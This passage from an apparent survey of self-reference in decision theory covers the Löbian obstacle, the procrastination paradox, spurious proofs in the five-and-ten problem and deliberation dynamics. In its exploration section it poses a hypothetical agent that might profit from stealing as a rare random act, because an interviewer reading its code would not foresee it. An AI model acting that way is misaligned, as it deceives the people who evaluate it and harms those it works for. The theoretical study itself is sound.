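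*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) shows that a truthful machine can know its own exact code if it does not know that it is truthful. For each number n, Alexander writes down a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, some principles about knowledge, and the statement that the machine knows φ exactly when program n outputs φ. The axioms leave out the claim that whatever the machine knows is true.

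The machine will know whatever follows from these axioms, and from any n we can compute the code of a program that lists those consequences. For most n, program n outputs something else, so the axiom about the machine's code is false. But Kleene's recursion theorem, a general form of the quine trick, guarantees that for some n, program n lists the same consequences, which makes the axiom true. Alexander checks that the other axioms are also true, so everything the machine knows is true, although the machine does not know this.

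Timothy Carlson had proved a converse in 2000, confirming a conjecture by William Reinhardt. A machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which. It then knows that some program outputs exactly what it knows, but it cannot give that program's number. It therefore cannot translate "I know φ" into a definite statement of arithmetic, which the argument from Löb's theorem requires. *Self-referential theories* (2020) adds that the machine knows these things only "in a local sense", through infinitely many separate statements rather than one general axiom.

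These machines know every consequence of their axioms, which no real program does. Still, the two results show that an agent cannot always add a true fact about itself to what it already knows about itself. If Carlson's machine found out exactly which program it was, it would have to stop being certain that it was truthful.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the robot can replace its control software with a new version. The new version will make decisions that the robot has not thought of, so the robot has to decide whether to trust the reasoning behind them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that an agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. They called this the Löbian obstacle.

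Their agent takes an action a only if it has proved in T that a → G, where G says that the agent's goal is achieved. This rule concerns only the action that the agent really takes, which is how it avoids the five-and-ten problem. Suppose a is the action of switching on a successor that follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that for every action b,

the successor does b → □(b → G).

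To approve the successor, it has to prove that

the successor does b → G.

The missing step is □(b → G) → (b → G), or "if the successor has proved that b achieves the goal, then it does." The agent needs this step for every b because it does not know which one the successor will choose. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the step only if it already proves b → G, so the agent would have to prove that every action achieves the goal, even foolish ones. Without the step, the agent cannot approve the successor. Adding "provable implies true" to T for every statement would supply the step, but T would then prove everything, including 0 = 1, and the agent could justify any action.

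Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, put the problem in terms of expected utility. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. Another part of the agent, which it doesn't fully trust, can suggest an alternative, but the agent takes it only if it comes with a proof in T that it is at least as good as the default. Anyone who believes T's theorems should think that this design does at least as well as always taking the default. But the agent cannot use this argument to approve a successor with the same design. If T could prove that all such proofs about the successor's actions were reliable, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that every action the successor could take was at least as good as the successor's default, so the default would have to be the worst action available.

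In this model, an agent that leaves its code unchanged still has a successor, which is itself at the next step, so the obstacle applies to trusting its future self as much as to building a new machine. The obstacle does not depend on broken hardware. Fallenstein and Soares assign a separate probability to the successor not running as designed, and the argument fails even if that probability is zero.

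The agent could avoid the obstacle by predicting what its successor will do and proving for itself that this is a good idea, but then it would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through a new city and works out the details on the way. They use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning that lets an agent trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do.

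The obstacle also applies to real machines that can search only for short proofs, because there is a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited time and memory. A better reason to doubt that the obstacle matters in practice is that agents do not reason about the physical world by formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares accept this, but argue that proof is a natural way to reason about the source code of a future version, at least for an agent that wants to be very confident in that version.

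### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on.

After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and cannot approve another. Starting with a larger number only postpones this, and each rewrite still needs a weaker theory, which is odd for self-improvement. Alexander reports a similar pattern for groups of machines. They can all know one another's exact codes if each is sure of the truthfulness only of machines below it in some order. Under modest assumptions about what the machines know, this order cannot go down forever.

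Another option is to keep the theory and change the rule for acting on it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers an agent that should act if A is true. Its programmers might let it act on a proof of A, on a proof that A is provable, on a proof that it is provable that A is provable, and so on. But the agent might prove only that either A is true or A is provable. It should act in both cases, but it has not proved either one, so none of its rules applies. The programmers could add a rule for this case, but by Löb's theorem, no consistent addition to the system will let the agent infer A from "A is provable" in general, if "provable" includes what the enlarged system can prove.

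### Putting it off forever

An agent that simply trusts its successors faces a different danger. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in the same situation at the next step.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent that needs a button pressed considers doing nothing now. At the next step, it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts its later proofs, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that waiting is safe. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

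The paradox has a counterpart in logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves that all the next one's theorems are true. An agent could use these theories to approve successors forever. But Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that if the theories in such a sequence extend PA, they have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains the ordinary numbers plus extra "numbers" that counting up from zero never reaches. The theories are therefore consistent but wrong about the ordinary numbers. One of them may prove that the button gets pressed at some step when the only such steps are extra numbers, and an agent that waits for one of those steps will wait forever.

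An agent that uses ZFC does press the button. It cannot prove that its later self will be reliable, so it cannot justify doing nothing, and it takes its default action of pressing. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects this agent from procrastinating, and that any way around the obstacle must prevent procrastination by some other means.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the agent has made an elementary mistake. At each step it puts off pressing the button until the next, but there is no last step at which it has to press it. The button will get pressed if the universe is finite or if the agent has built in a limit on how often it can defer. This is a good diagnosis, and it suggests a remedy for goals with deadlines. The descending theories T₇ to T₀ also supply a last step, but only through the limit on rewrites that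 made them unattractive. An agent with an open-ended goal still needs some reason to stop waiting.

The paradox also counts against a proposal in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that they are reliable, even though it cannot prove this. The paper proposes that the agent holds this belief outside its formal logic, where Löb's theorem does not apply, and can extend it to proofs found by other agents. However, the reasoning about the button requires only enough trust in a successor's conclusions. If a belief outside the logic is strong enough for the agent to approve any successor that relies on the same proofs, the agent can also approve doing nothing.

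### Trusting a successor about some statements only

An agent can trust an endless line of successors if it trusts them only about certain kinds of statement. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano that defines each theory Tₙ (not the ones above) as PA plus one axiom:

if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

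For any particular n, PA can check whether n encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove that this works for every n, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. This gap keeps Löb's theorem from making the theories inconsistent. Unlike the earlier infinite sequence, these theories prove only true statements about the ordinary numbers if ZFC is consistent.

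An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust that theory's proofs of claims that a single counterexample would refute. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves "the world is not destroyed at any time", and this is false. Then the world is destroyed at some time t. If the world is computable, Tₙ₊₁ can also prove what happens up to time t, and so prove that the claim is false. Tₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent, but Tₙ proves that it is consistent. An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁ for the goal of never destroying the world. The argument doesn't work for claims such as "someone will eventually press the button", which no amount of waiting can refute.

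Fallenstein and Soares extend this method to agents that add up utility over time and give later steps less weight. To show that a new plan is at least as good as the default, such an agent must prove that, at every point, the utility the new plan has earned so far plus the most it could still earn is at least what the default earns by any point. If this is false, a finite calculation will show that it is.

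Giving less weight to later steps works like a deadline. Suppose the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent gets a utility of 1 at each step from the moment it presses the button. If it waits at the first step, it can earn at most 1/2 in total. If it presses at once, it earns 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 in the first two steps alone. This short calculation disproves the claim that waiting is at least as good, so a reliable theory cannot prove that claim.

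Logicians are still finding out which endless sequences of this kind exist. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) studies when each theory in a sequence can prove that the next has a stronger form of consistency. Whether this is possible depends on how strong that form is, how complex a definition the sequence needs, and even how the sequence is encoded in arithmetic.

According to *Vingean Reflection*, a discussion of open problems, at least two constructions avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The paper presents neither as a complete solution, partly because they leave open how an agent could come to trust itself by reasoning about itself as an ordinary part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant note that the results up to 2019 apply only to restricted kinds of agent, such as one that looks for an action that is good enough rather than the best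 one.

### Probability in place of proof

Most agents have to act on beliefs they cannot prove, so it matters whether the obstacle also applies to probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not, but he did not show that agents that reason this way would trust their successors. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues, meant to avoid the obstacle, still suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

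*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) supplies some of the positive results that Armstrong left out. It looks for conditions under which an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent keeps them as it changes over time, and sketches basic results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

These results assume a lot of self-knowledge. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes an assumption that roughly requires the agent to know what its later self will find best, allowing the agent to be wrong about this by an amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only once and its other steps are exact, so the error in the final result is also at most ε. An agent that is slightly wrong about its later choices is therefore only slightly wrong about the value of leaving them to its later self. This doesn't guarantee that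 the agent will tile, since an error that never shrinks could remain an obstacle.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses a hypothetical "heuristic estimator", a program that would estimate a quantity without needing complete proofs or perfect self-knowledge. It would use the arguments it had and revise its estimate when it got a better one. It would trust itself if evidence that a good argument exists for a large value raised its estimate before it had seen the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, because the program can move its estimate towards a conclusion without treating it as certain. But the proposal is hard to test without a clearer idea of how such an estimator would work.

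## Knowing one's own choice before making it

An agent that can read its own code may work out which act it will choose before it has finished comparing its options, which can make the comparison impossible.

Suppose a machine designed to get as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will take the five, then P(ten) = 0, and the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0, which is undefined, for every outcome of taking the ten. An EDT agent needs these probabilities to judge what the ten is worth. Meulemans and colleagues note the same problem in their framework, where an agent judges an act by conditioning its model of the universe on that act. If the model gives the act probability zero, it makes no prediction about what would follow.

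A machine that reasons by proof gets an answer, but the answer is useless. In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Once the machine has proved that it won't take the ten, it can prove "if I take the ten, I get $10", but it can also prove the same statement with $0 or a million dollars in place of $10.

### The five-and-ten problem

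Demski and Garrabrant use this choice to show how an agent can take the wrong bill. The agent A and the universe U are both programs, and they can refer to each other's code by quining.

```
A():
    for a fixed time, look for proofs of sentences like
        "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y"
        where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                return 10

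U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

A takes the five if it searches for long enough, even though we would expect it to find no proof with x > y and so to take the ten by default.

To see why, let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0." Let T be the theory in which A looks for proofs, and write □P for "T proves P", as before.

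1. Assume □P.
2. A's search finds the proof. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so A returns 5.
3. U returns whatever A returns, so U returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false condition and is also true.
5. So □P → P. T can go through steps 1 to 4 by reading the two programs, so T proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
7. A finds the proof and returns 5.

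This is a spurious proof. It is valid, but taking the ten "leads to $0" only because A does not take the ten. A can't find the error by checking the proof, because every step is correct. A can't learn of it from experience either, because it never takes the ten and so never sees what it would get.

### How long the agent searches, and in what order

Step 2 assumes that A finds any proof of P that exists, but the proof might be too long for A's search. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't limit the proof's length, so the argument needs the version for agents with limited resources that Critch (2016) proves in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. A therefore takes the ten if it stops searching early, and the five if it searches for longer.

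Step 2 also depends on A's lopsided design. A may well prove that taking the ten leads to $10, but only a proof with x > y affects what it does. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a more natural agent would act on the first proof it found that ranked the two bills, whichever bill the proof favoured. Such an agent could prove step 2 only if it knew that it would not find a rival proof first.

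*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyzes an agent that knows its own search order. For each act, the agent goes through the possible utilities in the same fixed order, using an oracle to check whether PA proves that the act leads to that utility. It records the first utility for which a proof exists, then takes the act with the highest recorded utility.

If PA proves that the agent won't take some act, then it proves that the act leads to every utility, so the agent records whichever one it tests first. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice depends only on the true utilities, the utility it tests first for each act, and its rule for breaking ties. Applied to the two bills, his theorem gives these results:

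| Tested first for the five | Tested first for the ten | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | Five |
| $10 | $0 | Five |
| $0 | $0 | Whichever bill the agent prefers in a tie |
| $0 | $10 | Ten |
| $10 | $10 | Ten |

The third row is the most surprising, because testing utilities in ascending order looks harmless. If the agent breaks ties in favor of the $5, it proves that it won't take the $10, records $0 for that option, and takes the $5. If it breaks ties in favor of the $10, it takes the $10, but only after spuriously proving that taking the $5 would yield $0.

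Benson-Tilsen concludes that knowledge of one's own search order is dangerous. He also proves that the only kind of order that guarantees the best act, whatever the true utilities are, is one that starts from the highest possible utility for every act. If an agent using this order had ruled out an act, it would assign that act the maximum utility and take it, so a reliable theory can't rule the act out.

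Another natural design is to check short proofs first. This works in the simple problem, where the proof that taking the ten leads to $10 is very short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows how it can fail by accident. Suppose U runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The intended proof has to follow the calculation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof can skip that part of U and may now come first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of $0 instead, the agent might correctly take the five, but because of a spurious proof.

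A short proof is also not a reliable sign that a conclusion should be trusted. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs a case in which arithmetic proves two opposite conclusions from the same false assumption, and the one with the much shorter proof is not the one we would intuitively accept.

### A malicious proof searcher

In Slepnev's main example, an agent receives a proof from an adversarial program and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some act leads to utility u and that any other act leads to at most u, the agent takes that act. Otherwise it decides for itself. Act 1 yields utility 5, and any other act yields 10.

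The other program, Q, goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of this sentence, X:

if the agent takes act 1 on receiving Q's output, it gets 5, and if it does anything else, it gets at most 5.

Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof and gives it to the agent, which checks it, takes act 1 and gets 5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem X is provable, so Q does find a proof and the agent does take act 1.

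X has to mention Q because a proof can't contain a full copy of itself. Describing the proof as "Q's output" avoids the need for a copy, just as a quine avoids storing its own text.

An agent that would have taken the 10 if left alone has lost 5 by accepting free, true information that it had checked. Slepnev concludes that an agent cannot safely rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can lead it to choose arbitrary acts. The adversary resembles the forecaster who announces only predictions that will come true and can steer anyone who does as predicted.

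Advice in the form of probabilities can do the same damage. A comment on Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. An adviser assigns 99% probability to "act 1 leads to 1" and 99% to "act 2 leads to 5". The agent takes act 2 and gets 5, which makes both statements true. The adviser would therefore score well on a test that penalized false beliefs.

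### Uncertainty about the hardware

A common reply is that no real agent can be certain what it will do, because even if it knows its code perfectly, it can't know that its hardware will run the code correctly. So an agent that treats its choice as uncertain gives up only unjustified certainty.

Demski and Garrabrant answer that the argument often still works when the agent has a little doubt. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way within that 95%.

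An agent's doubt about what it will choose makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but may not make them sensible. In their example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path would be worth 10 to a healthy agent, but a damaged agent loses 100 wherever it goes. The agent expects 10 − 100 = −90 if it goes right, so it goes left. This is a correct conditional expectation, but it describes damaged agents, and the agent needs to know the value of going right undamaged. If this reasoning is also why the agent always goes left, it will never go right undamaged and learn that doing so is worth 10.

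The agent that wouldn't pet a kitten because petting was evidence of a parasite made the same mistake. The cosmic-ray case is worse in one respect, because the agent's own policy creates the correlation between the act and the bad news.

An agent can also block the Löbian proof by giving proved statements a little less than full confidence. Demski calls this unprincipled in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. Bringing an agent's beliefs closer to what it can prove is normally an improvement, but here it would make the agent's decisions much worse.

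### Forced exploration

The agent can instead make sure that it sometimes takes each act. Under epsilon-exploration, it takes every act with some small probability ε and learns from what happens. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. To ensure this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent do something else if it is too sure what it will do.

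Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tests exploration on an agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the way a betting market sets prices. Without exploration, one rich trader can keep the agent taking the five forever by betting that the agent will get very little if it takes the ten. Bets about an action are cancelled if the agent doesn't take it, so the trader never loses money, however absurd its bets. With exploration, the agent sometimes takes the ten and the trader loses money. The agent eventually takes the ten in all but a fraction ε of its choices.

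The remaining mistakes could be disastrous if one of the acts is dangerous. Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that an act may have different consequences when nobody could have predicted it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. The agent might benefit from stealing as a rare, random experiment, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off, but it would lose the job if it stole regularly. An agent that learns about stealing from its experiments could therefore wrongly conclude that it would benefit from stealing regularly.

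In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability that a predictor gave to its taking the five. An agent that almost always takes the five gets about $105 each time, and one that almost always takes the ten gets about $10. But the predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so when it does, the bonus is the same whichever bill it takes, and the ten always looks $5 better. The agent therefore learns to take the ten and gets much less money than it could have.

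### Acting against proofs about oneself

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that gives up self-knowledge deliberately. Slepnev described it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) as playing chicken with the universe:

1. If T proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a utility that T proves the act leads to.
3. Take the act with the highest utility.

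If T proved that the agent wouldn't take the ten, the agent would take it, and T would have proved a falsehood. So if T proves only truths, it can't prove that the agent won't take the ten, and the agent never has to carry out the first step. T also can't prove that taking the ten leads to $0, because it can prove from U's code that taking the ten leads to $10, and the two results together would imply that the agent doesn't take it.

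The rule as stated needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists. In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev replaced the oracle with a long search. The agent finds one proof about each act and notes the length L of the longest. It then checks every proof shorter than 10ᴸ to see whether any shows that it won't take some act. This protects it from spurious proofs unless the genuine ones are exponentially longer. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* rediscovered the rule, and Nesov commented there that later versions in a logic of provability don't use the rule.

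*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that contradictions can arise in another way. Suppose an agent will choose 5 and always pictures the number it is about to choose. From a brain scan, we might prove that it will picture only 5 without first proving what it will choose. If it chose 10, it would also picture 10, which contradicts what we proved, so anything follows from its choosing 10. However, anyone who has proved this much can prove in one short step that the agent won't choose 10, which triggers the rule. The objection therefore works only against an agent that stops searching for proofs too early. It is harder to answer the essay's other complaint, that the rule prevents one kind of contradiction but doesn't specify what would happen if the agent took another act.

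Benson-Tilsen is also uneasy about the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It isn't clear whether an agent would keep this rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. A probabilistic version could have the agent take any act to which it gives probability zero, but in one framework this might only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal.

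Refusing to obey proofs about oneself doesn't solve every problem of this kind. *Pitfalls with proofs* explains Demski's puzzle about a robot that has to cross a river. Swimming is worth 0 and crossing a bridge safely is worth 1. A troll under the bridge can read the robot's mind and will blow the bridge up if the robot crosses without expecting to gain by it.

Suppose the robot proves that if it crosses, the bridge will blow up. It then expects to lose by crossing, so if it crossed anyway, the troll would blow up the bridge. Proving the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem the robot can prove it. The robot therefore swims, even if it started out confident that the bridge was safe. Playing chicken doesn't help, because the proof is about what would happen if the robot crossed rather than whether it will cross. Exploration doesn't help either, because the troll blows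 up the bridge whenever the robot crosses as an experiment.

### Hiding the code from the reasoning

All these arguments need a theory that includes the agent's real code. A comment on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes leaving that code out. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent removes the axiom that describes its own program, adds the axiom "A returns 10", and works out what U returns. It then does the same for the $5. The results are $10 and $5. The argument from Löb's theorem doesn't go through, because the reasoning can't refer to how the agent responds to proofs.

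Another commenter points out that this restores the barrier between the agent and the world. An agent that reasons this way treats its own act as something that comes from outside, as Alexei treats a button press.

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* builds the same idea into the agent. The agent evaluates an act by imagining itself replaced with an otherwise identical program that simply performs that act in the present situation. A commenter describes this as essentially CDT. Its author accepts that the approach loses something when agents can read each other's code. Suppose the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own. It will defect against a program that always cooperates or always defects. An agent that considers only these two replacements concludes that it should defect, although its real code might have secured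 mutual cooperation.

The agent also has to know which parts of the world to replace. In the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev considers a world that contains the agent's program and a slightly altered program that always gives the same output as the agent's. An agent that replaces only its own program will treat the other as independent, and may defect against a player that is certain to make the same choice. A proof about the agent's real code could have shown that the two outputs match.

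### Judging only the act one takes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent takes an act only if it has proved that the act achieves its goal. It can know its own code and still avoid the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein explains that a spurious proof is about an act that the agent doesn't take. This agent uses a proof only to justify taking the act that the proof is about, so the condition "if I take this act" is true whenever the agent relies on the proof.

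Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has the goal of getting at least $7. If it found a proof that taking the $5 achieves this goal, it would take the $5 and fall short, so the theory it uses for proofs would have proved a falsehood. A reliable theory contains no such proof. The agent can prove that taking the $10 achieves the goal, so it takes the $10.

The drawback is that the agent can't look for the best act. If its goal were to get at least $4, it might take either bill. The problem returns once the agent compares acts, even in a limited way. Fallenstein considers an agent that takes a default act unless it finds a proof that another act is better. If the default is to take the $10 bill, the agent might prove that the default yields only $1 and therefore take the $5 bill, which makes the proof's assumption false.

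### Whether the agent is just badly designed

People choosing between $5 and $10 take the $10 without any trouble, even if they know in advance that they will. Demski and Garrabrant agree, and consider what such a person might think about taking the $5. The thought may be absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!", but it still makes the $5 look bad, so the person takes the $10. A formal agent can do the reverse and take the $5 while holding absurd beliefs about the $10. It seems hard for a person to do this, and nobody has fully explained what prevents it.

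One explanation is that people don't use such a foolish decision procedure. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* makes this point with an agent that can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink coffee. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that it will kill itself, so it does. The rule is plainly at fault, since a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem follows a similar rule, though less obviously.

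This is a fair criticism of Demski and Garrabrant's program, in which finding a proof can lead only to taking the five, and they admit that they "slightly cheated" here. It is a weaker criticism of the agents that Slepnev and Benson-Tilsen describe, which treat their acts alike and go wrong because of a detail such as the order in which they test utilities.

A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to the agent's using the "if" of formal logic where it needs the "if" of "what would happen if". It argues that a designer should supply the second kind directly, as CDT does. Demski accepts that any separate account of what would happen gets the robot over the troll's bridge.

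But decision theorists still need an account of what Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call "counterpossibles", meaning claims about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. A deterministic program that returns 5 cannot return 10, just as 2 + 2 cannot be 5, yet it has to consider returning 10 to compare the two bills. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that functional decision theory also needs such an account, and that its proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one.

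Demski and Garrabrant think the puzzle shows that we don't understand what it means to evaluate an act the agent won't take, even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum. They say they aren't worried that future machines will be confused by knowing their own acts. The answer looks obvious to us because we stand outside the problem. We have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, a division the agent itself can't observe, so we can imagine replacing the agent with a different one.

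In the five-and-ten problem, a designer can specify which parts of the world change with the agent's act, and the agent will take the ten. This is harder if the world also contains a copy of the agent or a prediction of what it will do, because the designer has to decide whether these should change with the act too. EDT and CDT disagree about this in Newcomb's problem.

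## Deliberation as a source of information about oneself

An agent can learn what it will probably do without proving anything about its code, by noticing which option it is leaning towards while it is still comparing them. Usually this makes no difference to the comparison. For example, a diner who notices she is leaning towards the fish has learned nothing about how the fish tastes. But if someone has already acted on a forecast of the choice, or if the leaning is a symptom of some hidden condition, the leaning is evidence about what the options are worth. Taking that evidence into account may then change which option the agent leans towards.

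### The mean demon

Skyrms illustrates this with a choice between two closed boxes, A and B. A mean demon, who is good at predicting the agent, has put $1,000 in A if she predicted it would take B, or $1,100 in B if she predicted it would take A. The story has the same form as Death in Damascus, which, according to *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978. In that story, a man tries to avoid the city where Death, who has predicted his movements, is waiting for him.

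Suppose the agent follows CDT and thinks the demon knows it exactly as well as it knows itself. If its current probability of taking A is p, it then also gives probability p to her having predicted A, so

value of A = $1,000 × (1 − p)

value of B = $1,100 × p

At p = 0.5, A is worth $500 and B is worth $550, so the agent leans towards B, but leaning towards B is evidence that the money is in A. The two boxes are equally good only when 1,000(1 − p) = 1,100p, so p = 10/21 (about 0.476). Each box is then worth about $524.

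Whether the agent gets there depends on how fast it changes its mind. Suppose each calculation makes it certain that it will take the better box. From p = 0.5 it prefers B, so p drops to 0. Now A is worth $1,000 and B nothing, so p jumps to 1. That makes B worth $1,100 and A nothing, and the agent swings back and forth for as long as it keeps calculating.

Now suppose the agent moves in small steps, raising p by k for each dollar by which A looks better than B, and lowering p in the same way when A looks worse. A is better by 1,000 − 2,100p dollars, which equals 2,100 × (10/21 − p). Each step therefore multiplies the gap between p and 10/21 by 1 − 2,100k. With k = 1/4,200, the gap halves each time, so an agent that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.69, 0.58 and 0.53 and settles at 10/21, or about 0.476. If k is above 1/1,050, each step overshoots 10/21 and leaves p farther from it than before, so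 the swings grow.

Other rules also work. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes one that multiplies each act's probability by the act's value and divides the result by the agent's average value over all its acts. In this example, that rule reaches 10/21 in one step from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

At 10/21 the agent has no reason to lean further either way, and CDT allows it to take either box. The agent expects $524 if it holds the forecast fixed. An onlooker who trusts the demon would expect the agent to leave with very little, because the demon has probably foreseen whichever box the agent takes.

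### What condition M requires of deliberation

Small steps stop the swinging, and Skyrms gives another reason for them by applying condition M to the stages of deliberation. If an agent is certain that it will take A, it is still certain on any supposition it thinks possible, including that it will later be less sure. M forbids this mismatch between present certainty and supposed later doubt, so an agent that is certain now must rule out changing its mind. An agent that thinks further deliberation might change its mind should therefore not jump to certainty.

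M also implies that an agent learns from deliberation only if it doesn't know in advance where it will end up. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." An agent that could foresee its shift from 0.9 to 10/21 should start at 10/21, so the steps in between are useful only to an agent that has not yet calculated the endpoint.

It also follows that deliberation must be unbiased. An act's current expected utility must equal the agent's present expectation of the utility it will later assign to that act. A robot that prepared to lift a crate by reviewing only the times its arm had worked would know in advance that the review would make it more confident, so by M it should not count the result as learning.

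### When deliberating is worse than choosing

Skyrms points out that Good's theorem does not justify a policy of always taking one more free step of deliberation, even though it seems to imply that a CDT agent should take every such step. If free information never ran out and the agent could always postpone its choice, it would never act, like the agent that put off pressing its button. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing after learning something, and this agent would never make the later choice.

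Reed Richter took the swinging in the mean demon case as a sign that CDT is mistaken. Sharvy and Harper replied that the agent could settle on a choice by randomizing, so Richter added a penalty for randomizing. In Skyrms's version, the demon boils in oil anyone she catches doing it. Skyrms thinks Richter misdescribed the agent's options, which are to decide now or to start a process that may leave it without a decision. CDT can recommend deciding now if there is any chance of getting stuck. If the agent can randomize safely, it can instead set a time limit and then randomize using whatever probabilities it has reached.

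A second example from Skyrms shows a danger other than getting stuck. An agent has to pick one of three shells after a very good predictor has placed the money.

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent takes shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Agent takes shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

If the agent becomes sure that it will take shell 2, shell 3 looks better, and vice versa. Only shell 1, which pays 10 cents, still looks best once the agent is sure of choosing it.

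Suppose the agent initially thinks that shells 2 and 3 are equally likely and shell 1 is very unlikely. Shell 2 is then worth about $105 and shell 3 about $60, so an agent that chose at once would take shell 2. If it deliberates in small steps, it instead settles where shell 2 is twice as likely as shell 3 and both are worth about $73. It can't break the tie by randomizing, because trying to randomize, even mentally, is fatal, and it gets nothing if it fails to decide. A rule that it must choose an equilibrium act would make it take shell 1, which has only 10 cents under it. Choosing shell 2 immediately would have earned it at least $10, even if the predictor had foreseen that choice.

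### Ratifiability and the introspection defence

Richard Jeffrey called an act ratifiable if it still looks best assuming the agent has finally decided on it. Let U(B ‖ A) be the utility the agent expects to assign to B once it has irrevocably chosen A. Then A is ratifiable if U(A ‖ A) ≥ U(B ‖ A) for every alternative B. Shell 1 is ratifiable, but neither of the demon's boxes is.

Jeffrey hoped that this requirement would bring EDT into line with CDT. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has finally decided on one box already has whatever evidence its decision provides about the prediction. Actually taking the second box would add $1,000 and, on this view, give the agent no further evidence. Therefore, only two-boxing is ratifiable.

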